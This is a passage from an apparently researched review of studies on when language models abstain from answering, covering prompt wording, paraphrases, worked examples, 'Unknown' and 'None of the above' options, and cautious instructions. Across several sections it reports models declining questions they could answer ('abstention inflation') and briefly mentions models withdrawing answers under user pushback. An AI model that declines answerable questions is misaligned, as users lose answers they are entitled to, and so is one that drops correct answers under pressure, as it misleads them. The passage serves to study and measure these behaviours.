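In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant text by putting about 10,000 tokens of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before each question. They collected 20 replies to each question without this text and 20 with it, at temperature 1.0, and measured the absolute change in the share of right answers on each question. To see how much change sampling alone would produce, they repeated the calculation with both groups of replies drawn from the runs without the extra text.

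| Model and question set | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question | Expected from sampling alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| gpt-5.4, SimpleQA | +0.4 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| gpt-5.5, SimpleQA | −0.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

As with the probes, the overall abstention rate stays steady while individual questions switch between being answered and not. But random variation from sampling accounts for about a third of this switching for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 60% on SimpleQA. A study of abstention that didn't account for this variation could easily overstate the effect of wording by a factor of two.

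These results measure accuracy, and the grader counts a reply without an answer as wrong, so a switch from a right answer to an abstention looks the same as a switch to an error. Abstentions probably explain little of the change for gpt-5.4 on SimpleQA. Zhang and colleagues had a model classify the new errors on questions where accuracy had changed by more than 20 points, and 96% were false factual claims.

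They also found that the extra text tended to change results more on questions where the model's result was more uncertain without it. The rank correlation was 0.21, and measurement noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. If abstention behaves the same way, irrelevant text would mostly affect questions near the threshold, pushing some toward answering and others toward abstaining and leaving the abstention rate almost unchanged. This is a guess from accuracy data, but it would explain how F1 can hold steady while the model declines different questions.

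### Paraphrased questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study something closer to ordinary abstention in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question, then discarded any that failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. Thirteen models answered the original and the paraphrases in free text. Each model always selected the most probable token, so sampling couldn't cause differences between its answers. Four judge models labelled each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

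Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the commonest label across the wordings. It mixes all three labels, but some models get so few SimpleQA questions right that almost every mismatch must be a switch between a wrong answer and an abstention. For Qwen-3 1.7B, the mismatch rate was 21.8%. It was right on 1.1% of the original questions, and "correct" was the commonest label on 0.6%. Right answers can therefore account for at most 1.7 points, which leaves at least 20.1% of questions on which the model switched between answering wrongly and abstaining. The same subtraction gives a minimum for other models:

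| Model | Mismatch rate (%) | Minimum share switching between a wrong answer and an abstention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16.3 | 11.8 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The bottom two models look stable mainly because they had little room to change. On a subset of SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B abstained on 97% of questions and LLaMA-3.1 8B on 95%. The subtraction doesn't work for stronger models. GPT-4o, for example, had a mismatch rate of 19.1%, but it answered about a fifth of the questions correctly, so its mismatches could be of any kind.

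Bad paraphrases can't explain much of this, since human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 97% of the SimpleQA pairs they reviewed. Grading errors may explain more, because a hedged reply can look like an answer in one wording and an abstention in another, but they seem unlikely to account for a fifth of all questions. The wording itself seems to affect whether small models guess or decline on questions they almost never get right.

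In another experiment, Faghih and colleagues had each model write its own paraphrases before answering. Six of seven models gave more right answers, which they present as an improvement, but several of those models also abstained much less. GPT-3.5's abstention rate fell from 51.3% to 19.4%. Its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its selective risk rose from 81% to 85%. The new prompt told the model to say when it didn't know, so the instructions don't explain the drop in abstention. GPT-4o abstained more often, with its rate rising from 53.6% to 62.7%.

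Paraphrases also need checking for small differences that affect the results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used five wordings of each message in which a user disputes a model's answer. Models appeared to withdraw their answers 0.9% of the time with one wording and 25% to 30% of the time with three others, which had left out a request to reconsider. Depending on the model, between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals were objections to the message itself. For example, when the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends.

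### One easy example

A worked example had more effect than typing errors on which questions Mistral declined, for every probe except token probability. The effect was largest for the more-information probe. Mistral asked for more information on 14.0% of MMLU questions with the original prompt, but on only 0.1% to 1.0% after one worked example, depending on the example. F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.02, and consistency fell to 0.04. The drop in rate explains most of the low consistency, because the IoU for declined questions can't exceed 0.07 when the rates are this far apart.

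The worked example for this probe contains a correct answer, the question of whether more information is needed, and the reply "No", in that order. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model copies this "No" even when it is uncertain.

Other results in the tables support this. The self-check example stops at the answer, so it contains no verdict to copy, and with it Mistral's rate of declining stayed between 44% and 55%, compared with 49% before. Llama 8B provides stronger evidence. The example reduced its requests for more information from 7.0% of questions to 1.0% or less, and its accuracy on the questions it accepted from 69% to between 53% and 61%. A gain in knowledge would be a poor explanation for fewer requests when accuracy also fell.

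But copying doesn't explain all of these results. In the none-of-the-above example, the right answer is one of the ordinary options, so a model that copies should choose "none of the above" less often. Mistral's rate fell with three of the four examples, but Llama 8B's rose from 7.3% to between 7.6% and 12.2%. With OLMo, the worked example reduced the consistency of the more-information probe only to 0.36, compared with 0.45 for extra spaces.

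The choice of example mattered more than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they describe the variance in consistency between examples as close to zero. With the stated-probability probe, Mistral declined 68%, 79%, 17% and 69% of MMLU questions when given each of four trivial examples. Each example ends with a stated probability of 1.0, which the model might copy, but the fitted threshold can also move, so the rates don't show whether the stated probabilities or the threshold changed.

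The tables also contain errors or mismatches. If Mistral's requests for more information fell from 14.0% to 1.0% or less, at least 85% of its decisions must have stayed the same, but the reported figure is 79%. For Llama 8B on HellaSwag, the one-example consistency results for two probes are identical to three decimal places, although the model declined very different numbers of questions under each. The collapse of the more-information probe is too large for such errors to explain, but small differences between probes deserve less trust.

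### What models might learn from examples

Worked examples that end in "I don't know" could affect abstention in at least three ways, which predict different results:

- If the examples only teach the reply format, a single "I don't know" should be enough, and adding more should make little difference.
- If the model copies the commonest reply, abstention should rise with the share of "I don't know" examples, on easy and hard questions alike.
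- If the model learns when to abstain, the new abstentions should fall mainly on questions it would get wrong. Attaching the "I don't know" replies to easy questions instead should remove the benefit.

There is little direct evidence on how worked examples with "I don't know" replies affect abstention. A clean test would vary the number, order or share of these replies while keeping the instructions fixed, but the main experiments with such examples also change other things.

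In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models questions about a passage that may or may not contain the answer. Earlier work, including that of Yin and colleagues (2023), who created the SelfAware question set, had treated a model's confidence as a sign of whether a question was answerable. Slobodkin's group asked whether the prompt's wording mattered too. Some prompts included a hint telling the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable. Some included two examples, both answerable unless the prompt also contained the hint, in which case one was unanswerable. The table gives F1 for recognising unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test.

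| Model | No hint, no examples | No hint, two examples | Hint, no examples | Hint, two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 37.3 | 52.6 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 46.3 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | 43.9 | 10.0 | 85.4 | 79.3 |

Two answered examples cut OPT-IML's score by more than three quarters, as expected if the model copies its examples. But they raised the scores of both Flan models, even though neither example showed an abstention. Perhaps the examples made the task clearer to these models, but the experiment doesn't test that. Once the prompt included the hint, adding examples made almost no difference to the Flan models' scores and lowered OPT-IML's. On MuSiQue, where an answer requires combining several passages, OPT-IML's score fell from 54.1 to 27.5 even though one of its two examples was unanswerable. The hint accounted for most of the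 improvement, but without examples it also lowered the word-overlap score on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the models' last-layer activity at the first word of each reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The classifier could tell the two kinds apart even when the prompt gave no hint and the model went on to answer, and a classifier trained on one question set also worked on others. The models' candidate replies to an unanswerable question often included one that identified it as unanswerable. So at least some of the time, the models detected that the answer was missing but failed to abstain. A hint or an example may have helped them express what they had detected, without teaching them which questions to decline.

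*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), a paper on training models to decline, used a better design for teaching when to abstain as a comparison condition. Its prompt contained five questions the model could answer, with the right answers, and five it couldn't, with refusals, so the refusals matched the model's own errors. To test whether the model learns when to abstain or only copies the refusals, a researcher would also need a version with the same ten questions but with refusals on the five the model could answer.

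Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, varied the share of examples marked "UNANSWERED", but they changed the strength of the instructions along with it. Their results are still useful, because they separate how often a model declines from how well it chooses what to decline. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate the correlation in three steps:

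1. They collect forced answers for the declined questions and count the usual four outcomes.
2. They treat declining and being wrong as two hidden, normally distributed scores, each with a cut-off that matches the observed rate, and find the correlation ρ between the scores that best fits the counts.
3. They convert ρ to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

For the invented model with counts of 60, 20, 10 and 10, ρ is about 0.38 and the index is about 0.36. If the model became more cautious but ranked the questions in the same order, the abstention rate would rise and the index should stay near 0.36. This assumes that the scores are normally distributed. The index also doesn't show whether the model declines the same individual questions.

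Pan and colleagues compared the most and least cautious prompts for five models on SimpleQA. On a normalised scale, the abstention rate rose by 0.98 on average and the share of right answers fell by 0.80, while the index changed by only 0.07. The cautious prompts seem to have shifted the threshold for abstaining, with little change in how well the models recognise their likely errors. Individual models varied more, with changes in the index ranging from −0.19 for one Qwen model to +0.42 for Gemma-3-12B. Because the instructions and the examples changed together, it is unclear whether the "UNANSWERED" examples alone would have had the same effect.

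## Adding an option to decline

Listing an option such as "Unknown" makes abstentions easy to count, but it can also change how the model answers. Ling and colleagues studied this in ten sets of experiments, mainly with three small commercial models that wrote out their reasoning before a final answer. They used two kinds of question:

- True-or-false logic problems: 500 from FLD, which consists of computer-generated nonsense like the puzzle about Kendra, and 500 from FOLIO, which uses more natural sentences.
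- Four-option exam questions: 500 from each of four sets, covering school science, medicine, general academic subjects and logical reasoning.

All of these questions had a correct answer among the original options, so "Unknown" was never the right reply.

### "Unknown" in logic problems and exam questions

The table gives the results for the logic problems in percent. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of answered questions that the model got right.

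| Model and question set | Right, no option | Right, with "Unknown" | Abstention rate | Right among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 93 |
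| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 94 |

On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of the logic problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On the exam questions, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any set.

A difference in uncertainty doesn't explain this contrast, because GPT-5.4-nano abstained more on the problems it had less reason to be unsure about. Without the option to decline, it got 84% of the FOLIO problems right and only 51% of the exam questions on logical reasoning. The better odds of guessing right between FOLIO's two answers account for only part of that gap. With the option, it abstained on 22% of the FOLIO problems and 5.6% of the exam questions.

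The two prompts also introduced the option differently. For the logic problems, Ling and colleagues changed the instruction from "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined" ("uncertain" on FOLIO). For the exam questions, they added "E. Unknown" to the list without changing the instruction. The logic prompt presented the third option as a normal answer, while the exam prompt didn't explain what the fifth was for. On exams, one of the four listed answers is normally right, and models have probably learned this pattern from their training text. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the instruction rather than the type of question.

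### Changing the label and its position

Ling and colleagues next varied the labels and order of the options. Replacing "True", "False" and "Unknown" with the letters A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. Moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed it by at most 4.1 points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference in any of 12 comparisons.

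The random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by 2.5 percentage points on average and by 6.2 at most. Only three of 12 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and all three showed slightly fewer abstentions with "Cerulean". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of the extra option triggers abstention, regardless of what the option means.

But the instruction still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", and the permitted replies were True, False and Cerulean. A model could work out that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined" by matching the three outcomes to the three labels. A cleaner test would keep the instruction as "true or false" and add "Cerulean" only to the list of replies. If models still chose it for a third of the problems, the claim about the option's mere presence would be much more convincing.

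### Whether the models knew the answers they declined

Ling and colleagues call the effect "abstention inflation" and argue that models abstain on questions they can answer. To test this, they told the model in the same conversation that each problem it had declined "can be reasoned out" and required it to choose True or False. The models got about 66% of these problems right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

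The paper turns this into an estimate of how many answers the models knew. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share α of the declined problems and guesses on the rest. Then

α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66

which gives α = 0.32, or about a third. Ling and colleagues call this a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect the limits of the model's knowledge. It isn't one, because it assumes that every problem is either fully known or a pure guess. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every declined problem would produce the same result without knowing any of the answers for certain. For a user who finds errors costly, abstaining at 66% confidence could be sensible.

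The six combinations of model and question set behind this average range from 52.5% to 83.4%. The lowest figure, for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, can't be distinguished from guessing. That combination also has the highest abstention rate, 69.4%. Ling and colleagues present it as their clearest evidence against genuine uncertainty, since the model declined more problems than it had previously got right, but the rerun suggests that the model's uncertainty about most of them was justified.

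The first run provides another estimate, one that doesn't depend on the encouraging follow-up message. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points and raised abstention by 34.5 points. If the results on the other problems stayed the same overall, the models had originally got about 57% of the declined problems right (19.8/34.5). The same calculation gives between 55% and 60% for each of the six combinations. By the paper's formula, a first-run accuracy of 57% would mean that the models knew only about 15% of the answers. The models may have done better in the follow-up because they had a second attempt or because they were told that the problem had a solution.

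On this estimate, the models were much less accurate on the problems they declined (57%) than on the logic problems as a whole (79%). If their first-run answers count as forced answers, they declined about 71% of the problems they would have got wrong and 25% of those they would have got right. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.46, and it would be 0 if abstention were unrelated to correctness. The models were clearly too cautious for anyone who wanted as many right answers as possible, but their abstentions were quite informative about their likely errors.

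In another follow-up, the models had to choose between two explanations for each abstention: that they had given up because the problem was too hard, or that the given information was insufficient for any answer. They chose the second for 94.6% to 100% of the problems. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of self-knowledge, because the models could often answer when they had to. But the original prompt had defined the third outcome as "undetermined given the facts", so the second explanation mostly repeats the original reply. The models may have missed the proof and concluded that there wasn't one, which would be a reasoning error that can occur without any uncertainty about the answer.

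The models used the option selectively. On 600 further problems whose correct label was "Unknown", they chose it 85.1% of the time. They also tended to decline the same problems repeatedly. In three further runs of each declined problem, they abstained all three times on 66.1% of the problems. That figure would have been 8.2% if every problem in a set had been equally likely to produce an abstention on each run. This consistency rules out random switching as the main cause. It doesn't show whether the abstentions are an artefact of the prompt or reflect real uncertainty, because a model that is reliably unsure about certain problems would also decline them repeatedly.

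On FLD, the abstention rate also rose with problem difficulty, measured by the number of steps in the shortest proof (rank correlation 0.32). The rate could still exceed 20% on problems needing only one to three steps, so proof length only partly explains abstention.

Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, at several sizes. In the two smallest, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of abstention. In the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models, tuning improved accuracy with almost no increase in abstention. If other families behave the same way, the large average effect in the three commercial models may partly reflect their small size. The commercial figures also need some caution, because Ling and colleagues accessed those models through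 a partner company's servers and report very different performance from the public versions.

### Reasoning traces and layers

The same paper also makes the stronger claim that the models work out the right answer and then override it with "Unknown" in the last stages of processing. Ling and colleagues first looked for the right answer in the models' written reasoning. They used DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to judge whether each piece of reasoning supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. Across all the logic problems, DeBERTa failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of the reasoning without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. Accuracy fell by far more than this 2.6-point difference, so adding the option seems to have left the reasoning largely intact.

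The declined problems, though, don't provide this evidence. DeBERTa found the right answer in 40.6% of the reasoning and the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference indistinguishable from chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and rely on the rerun instead.

One of Ling and colleagues' examples also counts against an override. A FOLIO problem states, among other facts, that Jack is an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is "either a human or a phone". The question is whether Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The official answer is "False", because Jack must be human and "either ... or" is meant to exclude his being a phone as well. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be a human and not a phone, that nothing in the facts made him an iPhone, and that the answer was therefore "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues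 count this reasoning as reaching "False". But a statement that doesn't follow from the facts isn't necessarily false, so the reasoning supports "Uncertain". The model's mistake was in the reasoning itself, which missed the exclusive "or".

The layer-by-layer test used three versions of OLMo 3 7B. Each passes its input through 33 layers, by the paper's count, and normally only the last produces a word. The test used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to every layer to show which words each layer would make most likely. Listing "UNKNOWN" as a permitted reply raised its score relative to the other replies mainly in the last eight layers. The average rise in those layers, on a log scale, was 13.9 for the version trained on sample replies, 4.7 for the base model and 0.6 for a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

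These differences are good evidence that training on sample replies makes a model more responsive to the option, but weak evidence of an override. One prompt named "UNKNOWN" and explained when to choose it, while the other didn't mention it, so the score for "UNKNOWN" was bound to be higher with the first. Ling and colleagues didn't test whether the middle layers held the right answer, and they describe this part of their claim as an inference. They also found that "UNKNOWN" had similar last-layer scores on problems the model declined and problems it answered wrongly, as one would expect if both kinds were hard for the model.

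### When none of the listed answers is right

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran the opposite test on medical questions, removing the correct answer so that declining became the right choice.

The replacement was "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The study tested 17 models, from 1-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on two sets of medical exam questions and one set of difficult real cases from a medical journal. It also varied the number of wrong options. The table gives results in percent for the real cases, with "None of the above" as the option to decline.

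| Wrong options | GPT-5.2, right answer listed: chose it | GPT-5.2, right answer replaced: declined | All models, listed: chose it | All models, replaced: declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 71.1 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 26.0 |

With three wrong options, random choice would produce an abstention 25% of the time, so the average model did no better than chance. Earlier tests gave similar results. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 48.5% or less, even when the prompt included worked examples with "None of the above" as the correct answer, so those models evidently didn't just copy the answer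 from their examples.

As wrong options were added, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell by 33 points and its accuracy by less than 12. Much of the fall in abstention follows from the task, though Guo and colleagues see it as a growing avoidance of abstention. To decline correctly, a model has to reject every wrong option. If GPT-5.2 rejected each one independently 83.8% of the time, it would reject two out of two 70% of the time and three out of three 59% of the time. The observed rates of 63% and 51% are somewhat lower. When the right answer is listed, a plausible wrong option doesn't cause an error as long as the right one looks better.

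Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit" and argue that it widens as models get larger. On the real cases with three wrong options, it grew from 23 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 39 in the largest, but hardly changed between the 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 (25.5 and 26.3 points). The gap can widen just because accuracy improves. The Llama results are more worrying because the abstention rate itself fell, from 42.5% at 8 billion parameters to 31.7% at 70 billion.

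Some of the paper's general statements don't match its tables. It describes every model as worse at abstaining than at answering, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model abstained correctly on 78.2% of questions in one exam set and answered 62.1% correctly. It also describes GPT-5.2 as the model that abstained least, but GPT-5.2 abstained most on the real cases with three wrong options.

### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

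The option's label made a large difference in these tests. With three wrong options on the real cases, GPT-5.2 declined about 50% of the time when the label was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". The average over all 17 models followed the same order. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, so the 5-point difference between the last two labels, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the drop from 50% to 25% is far too large to be.

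Guo and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that models prefer to decline in ways that preserve their authority and that training on human preferences causes this. A simpler explanation is that the two options mean different things. GPT-5.2 chose the right answer in 78.5% of these cases when it was listed, so it probably often knew the answer and could have noticed that it was missing. "None of the above" would then be true, while "I don't know" would be false. This helps explain the lower rate of "I don't know", though it doesn't justify choosing a wrong answer.

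*SATA-BENCH* (2025) adds a little supporting evidence from questions with several right answers. The model keeps selecting answers until it chooses an option to stop. Three small models were slightly worse at selecting the right number of answers when that option was "I don't know" than when it was "None of the above". Once a model has selected all the right answers, "None of the above" accurately describes the remaining options.

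Results from instructions that explain the option support the same conclusion. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, the option was always "ABSTAIN", but the explanation of it varied. The table shows how often models chose a wrong answer to mathematics questions they had previously solved in every run, after the right answer was removed.

| Model | Penalty for errors stated, nothing more | Instruction about uncertainty | Instruction that no answer may be right |
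| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

Telling the models about uncertainty barely helped and sometimes made results worse. The models could solve these problems, so they may not have been uncertain. The prompt needed to give them a reason to check whether their answer was on the list.

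However, differences in meaning between the labels can't fully explain how often models abstain. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from medical questions and added the option "I abstain", described as a safety-critical choice. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question itself, which gave the models every reason to abstain under any label.

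Guo and colleagues also offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above". They told models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were too unsure to decide. Across the three question sets, models chose "I don't know" only 5% to 9% of the time and a wrong answer 52% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

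They report that just adding this option can make models choose more wrong answers. For GPT-5.2 without written reasoning, wrong answers rose by 3 points on the real cases but fell by 2 on one of the exam sets. With 400 questions and a temperature of 0.7, shifts of this size could easily be random. Some small models shifted by 10 to 30 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the direction reversed depending on whether the model reasoned in writing first. The evidence that models rarely choose "I don't know" is much stronger than the evidence that offering it is generally harmful.

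### Listing the option or only allowing it

A prompt can also permit abstention without listing it among the answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions about long passages, after removing the right answer from 40% of the questions. One version listed "none of these" as an option, while the other allowed the reply "none" only in the instructions.

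All 11 models gave fewer wrong answers to the unanswerable questions when the option was listed. The average fell from 57% to 38%. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed little, from 12% to 10%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 98% to 46%. Small models in particular seem to overlook permission to decline unless it appears as one of the choices. (A fixed reply can have a strong effect outside multiple choice too, as with the "I abstain" line that Moon added to a prompt.)

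When the option was listed, models wrongly declined 9% to 27% of the questions whose answer was still among the choices. Eltahir and colleagues don't give this figure for the version that allowed "none" without listing it, so it is unclear exactly how much listing the option increased these errors. But ten of the 11 models declined more answerable questions with the listed option than in a third version, where five questions shared one long list of answers and the instructions allowed "none".

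### Arctic science

Models can differ greatly in how they use the same option to decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* gave models 194 questions drawn from research papers. Each question came with four answers plus "I abstain from answering", in random order. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer. Every model answered each version three times.

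The last column below is a rough calculation from the paper's published scores. It shows how often a model was right when it chose to answer a question whose options included the correct answer.

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer replaced | Rise in points | Right among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 52% |
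| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 59% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 92% |

Replacing the right answer raised abstention by about 5 points on average, which is small compared with the 63-point spread between models. After correction for multiple tests, the increase was significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

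Astra and Sol come from the same company but differ in how readily they abstain, so the company alone doesn't determine this. Astra seems to have declined questions it was less likely to get right. It was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, but it answered so few that it got only about 34% of all questions right, compared with Sol's 58%. If answering everything would have brought Astra level with Sol, it would have got about 38% of its declined questions right. Sonnet 5 also declined many questions, almost half, but it was right on only 59% of the rest, about the same as models that declined almost none. Either it chose poorly which questions to decline or it knew less to begin with, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two because it doesn't collect forced answers.

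Abstention rose only slightly on average, partly because a model that never learned the finding can't detect that it is missing from the list. But this can't fully explain the result for Sol, which chose the right answer to more than half the questions when it was listed but abstained on only 2% when it was removed. For many questions, Sol probably picked the most plausible option on the list without first arriving at an answer independently.

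It may be easier for a model to detect that no option is correct in mathematics, because it can calculate the answer and then look for it among the options. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong answer on 12.8% of the mathematics questions it had reliably solved, but on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved from a mix of subjects. The two sets also had different numbers of options, so the subject alone may not explain the gap.

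Language models wrote and checked the Arctic questions, no expert reviewed them, and their error rate is unknown. If some of the "wrong" answers were defensible, a model could reasonably have chosen one after the official answer was removed.

### Why the label matters in one study and not in another

Ling and colleagues found that even a nonsense word worked almost as well as "Unknown", while Guo and colleagues found that changing the label halved GPT-5.2's abstention rate. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways.

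The most important difference is probably whether the instruction or the label gave the option its meaning. In the logic problems, the instruction had already named a third outcome, and the label only had to stand for it. "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" therefore meant the same thing in that prompt, although the first normally describes the speaker and the second describes the problem. In the medical questions, the labels had different meanings, each describing either the answers or the model.

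Whether the right answer was available also matters. Every logic problem in the label tests had a right answer, so a model that chose the third option had usually failed to find a proof, and any label meaning "undetermined" would fit. The medical tests removed the right answer, so a model that noticed this had a true statement to choose under one label but a false or irrelevant one under the others.

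The models also differed. Ling and colleagues tested the labels on three small, recent models that wrote out their reasoning, while Guo and colleagues' main results come from 17 mostly older models that answered directly. Nobody has yet tested both sets of labels on the same models and questions, with the right answer sometimes present and sometimes missing, so we can only guess which of these differences matter most.

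### Whether the option changes confidence

Adding an option to decline could lower a model's confidence in its answer, or it could let the model abstain when its confidence was already low. Comparing abstention rates with and without the option can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model limited to "True" and "False" has no permitted way to abstain, however low its confidence.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tried to measure the uncertainty directly. For each medical exam question, they used the probabilities a model gave to the options to build a set of plausible answers, calibrated so that the sets would contain the right answer 90% of the time. Larger sets mean more uncertainty. Adding an abstain option at a random position generally enlarged the sets more than deleting key details from the question did, though GPT-4.1 was among the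 exceptions.

Some of this increase in uncertainty may be automatic, rather than evidence that the option itself makes models less certain. Adding the option gives the set one more possible member, and any probability the model gives to abstaining has to come from the other options. A model could therefore rank the medical answers exactly as before and still appear less certain.

A better measure would compare the ratios between the original answers' probabilities before and after adding the option to abstain. If the ratios stayed the same, the option would have changed only the decision whether to answer. Researchers can also measure confidence without the option and check whether it predicts which questions the model declines once the option is added, as Kumaran and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Neither method would show how often models abstain in ordinary conversation, where people rarely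 supply a list of permitted replies.

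## Instructions to be cautious, reasoning prompts and conversational pressure

A user who wants fewer mistakes is more likely to ask the model to be cautious than to add an option to a list. An instruction such as "only answer if you're sure" should raise the model's threshold for answering without changing its confidence. Looking at which additional questions the model declines to answer helps test whether this happens.

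### Warnings in Abstain-QA

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2024) introduced Abstain-QA, an early test of such instructions. It has 2,900 multiple-choice questions: 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, 1,000 simple factual questions from Pop-QA, and 900 questions about the scales of Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that models probably know little about. Every question includes the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so the correct response was to abstain.

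They compared three versions of the prompt:

- The standard version listed the option without saying when to use it.
- The abstain clause warned of "extreme negative impacts" from any error. It told the model to decline if it had "the slightest suspicion" that it didn't know, or if the right answer seemed to be missing.
- The extreme clause added that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes, and told the model to answer only if it was "super confident". Unless the prompt asked for written reasoning, this clause also forbade solving the problem step by step.

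The table gives abstention rates on MMLU in percent. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how many percentage points the abstain clause added on each half of the questions.

| Model | Standard | Abstain clause | Extreme clause | Rise, right answer missing | Rise, right answer listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.2 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 12.6 | 0.8 |
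| GPT-4 32K | 8.9 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.5 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11.9 | 24.5 | 18.4 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8.9 | 31.5 | 16.3 | 32.8 | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.9 | 64.2 | 26.1 | 52.8 | 47.8 |

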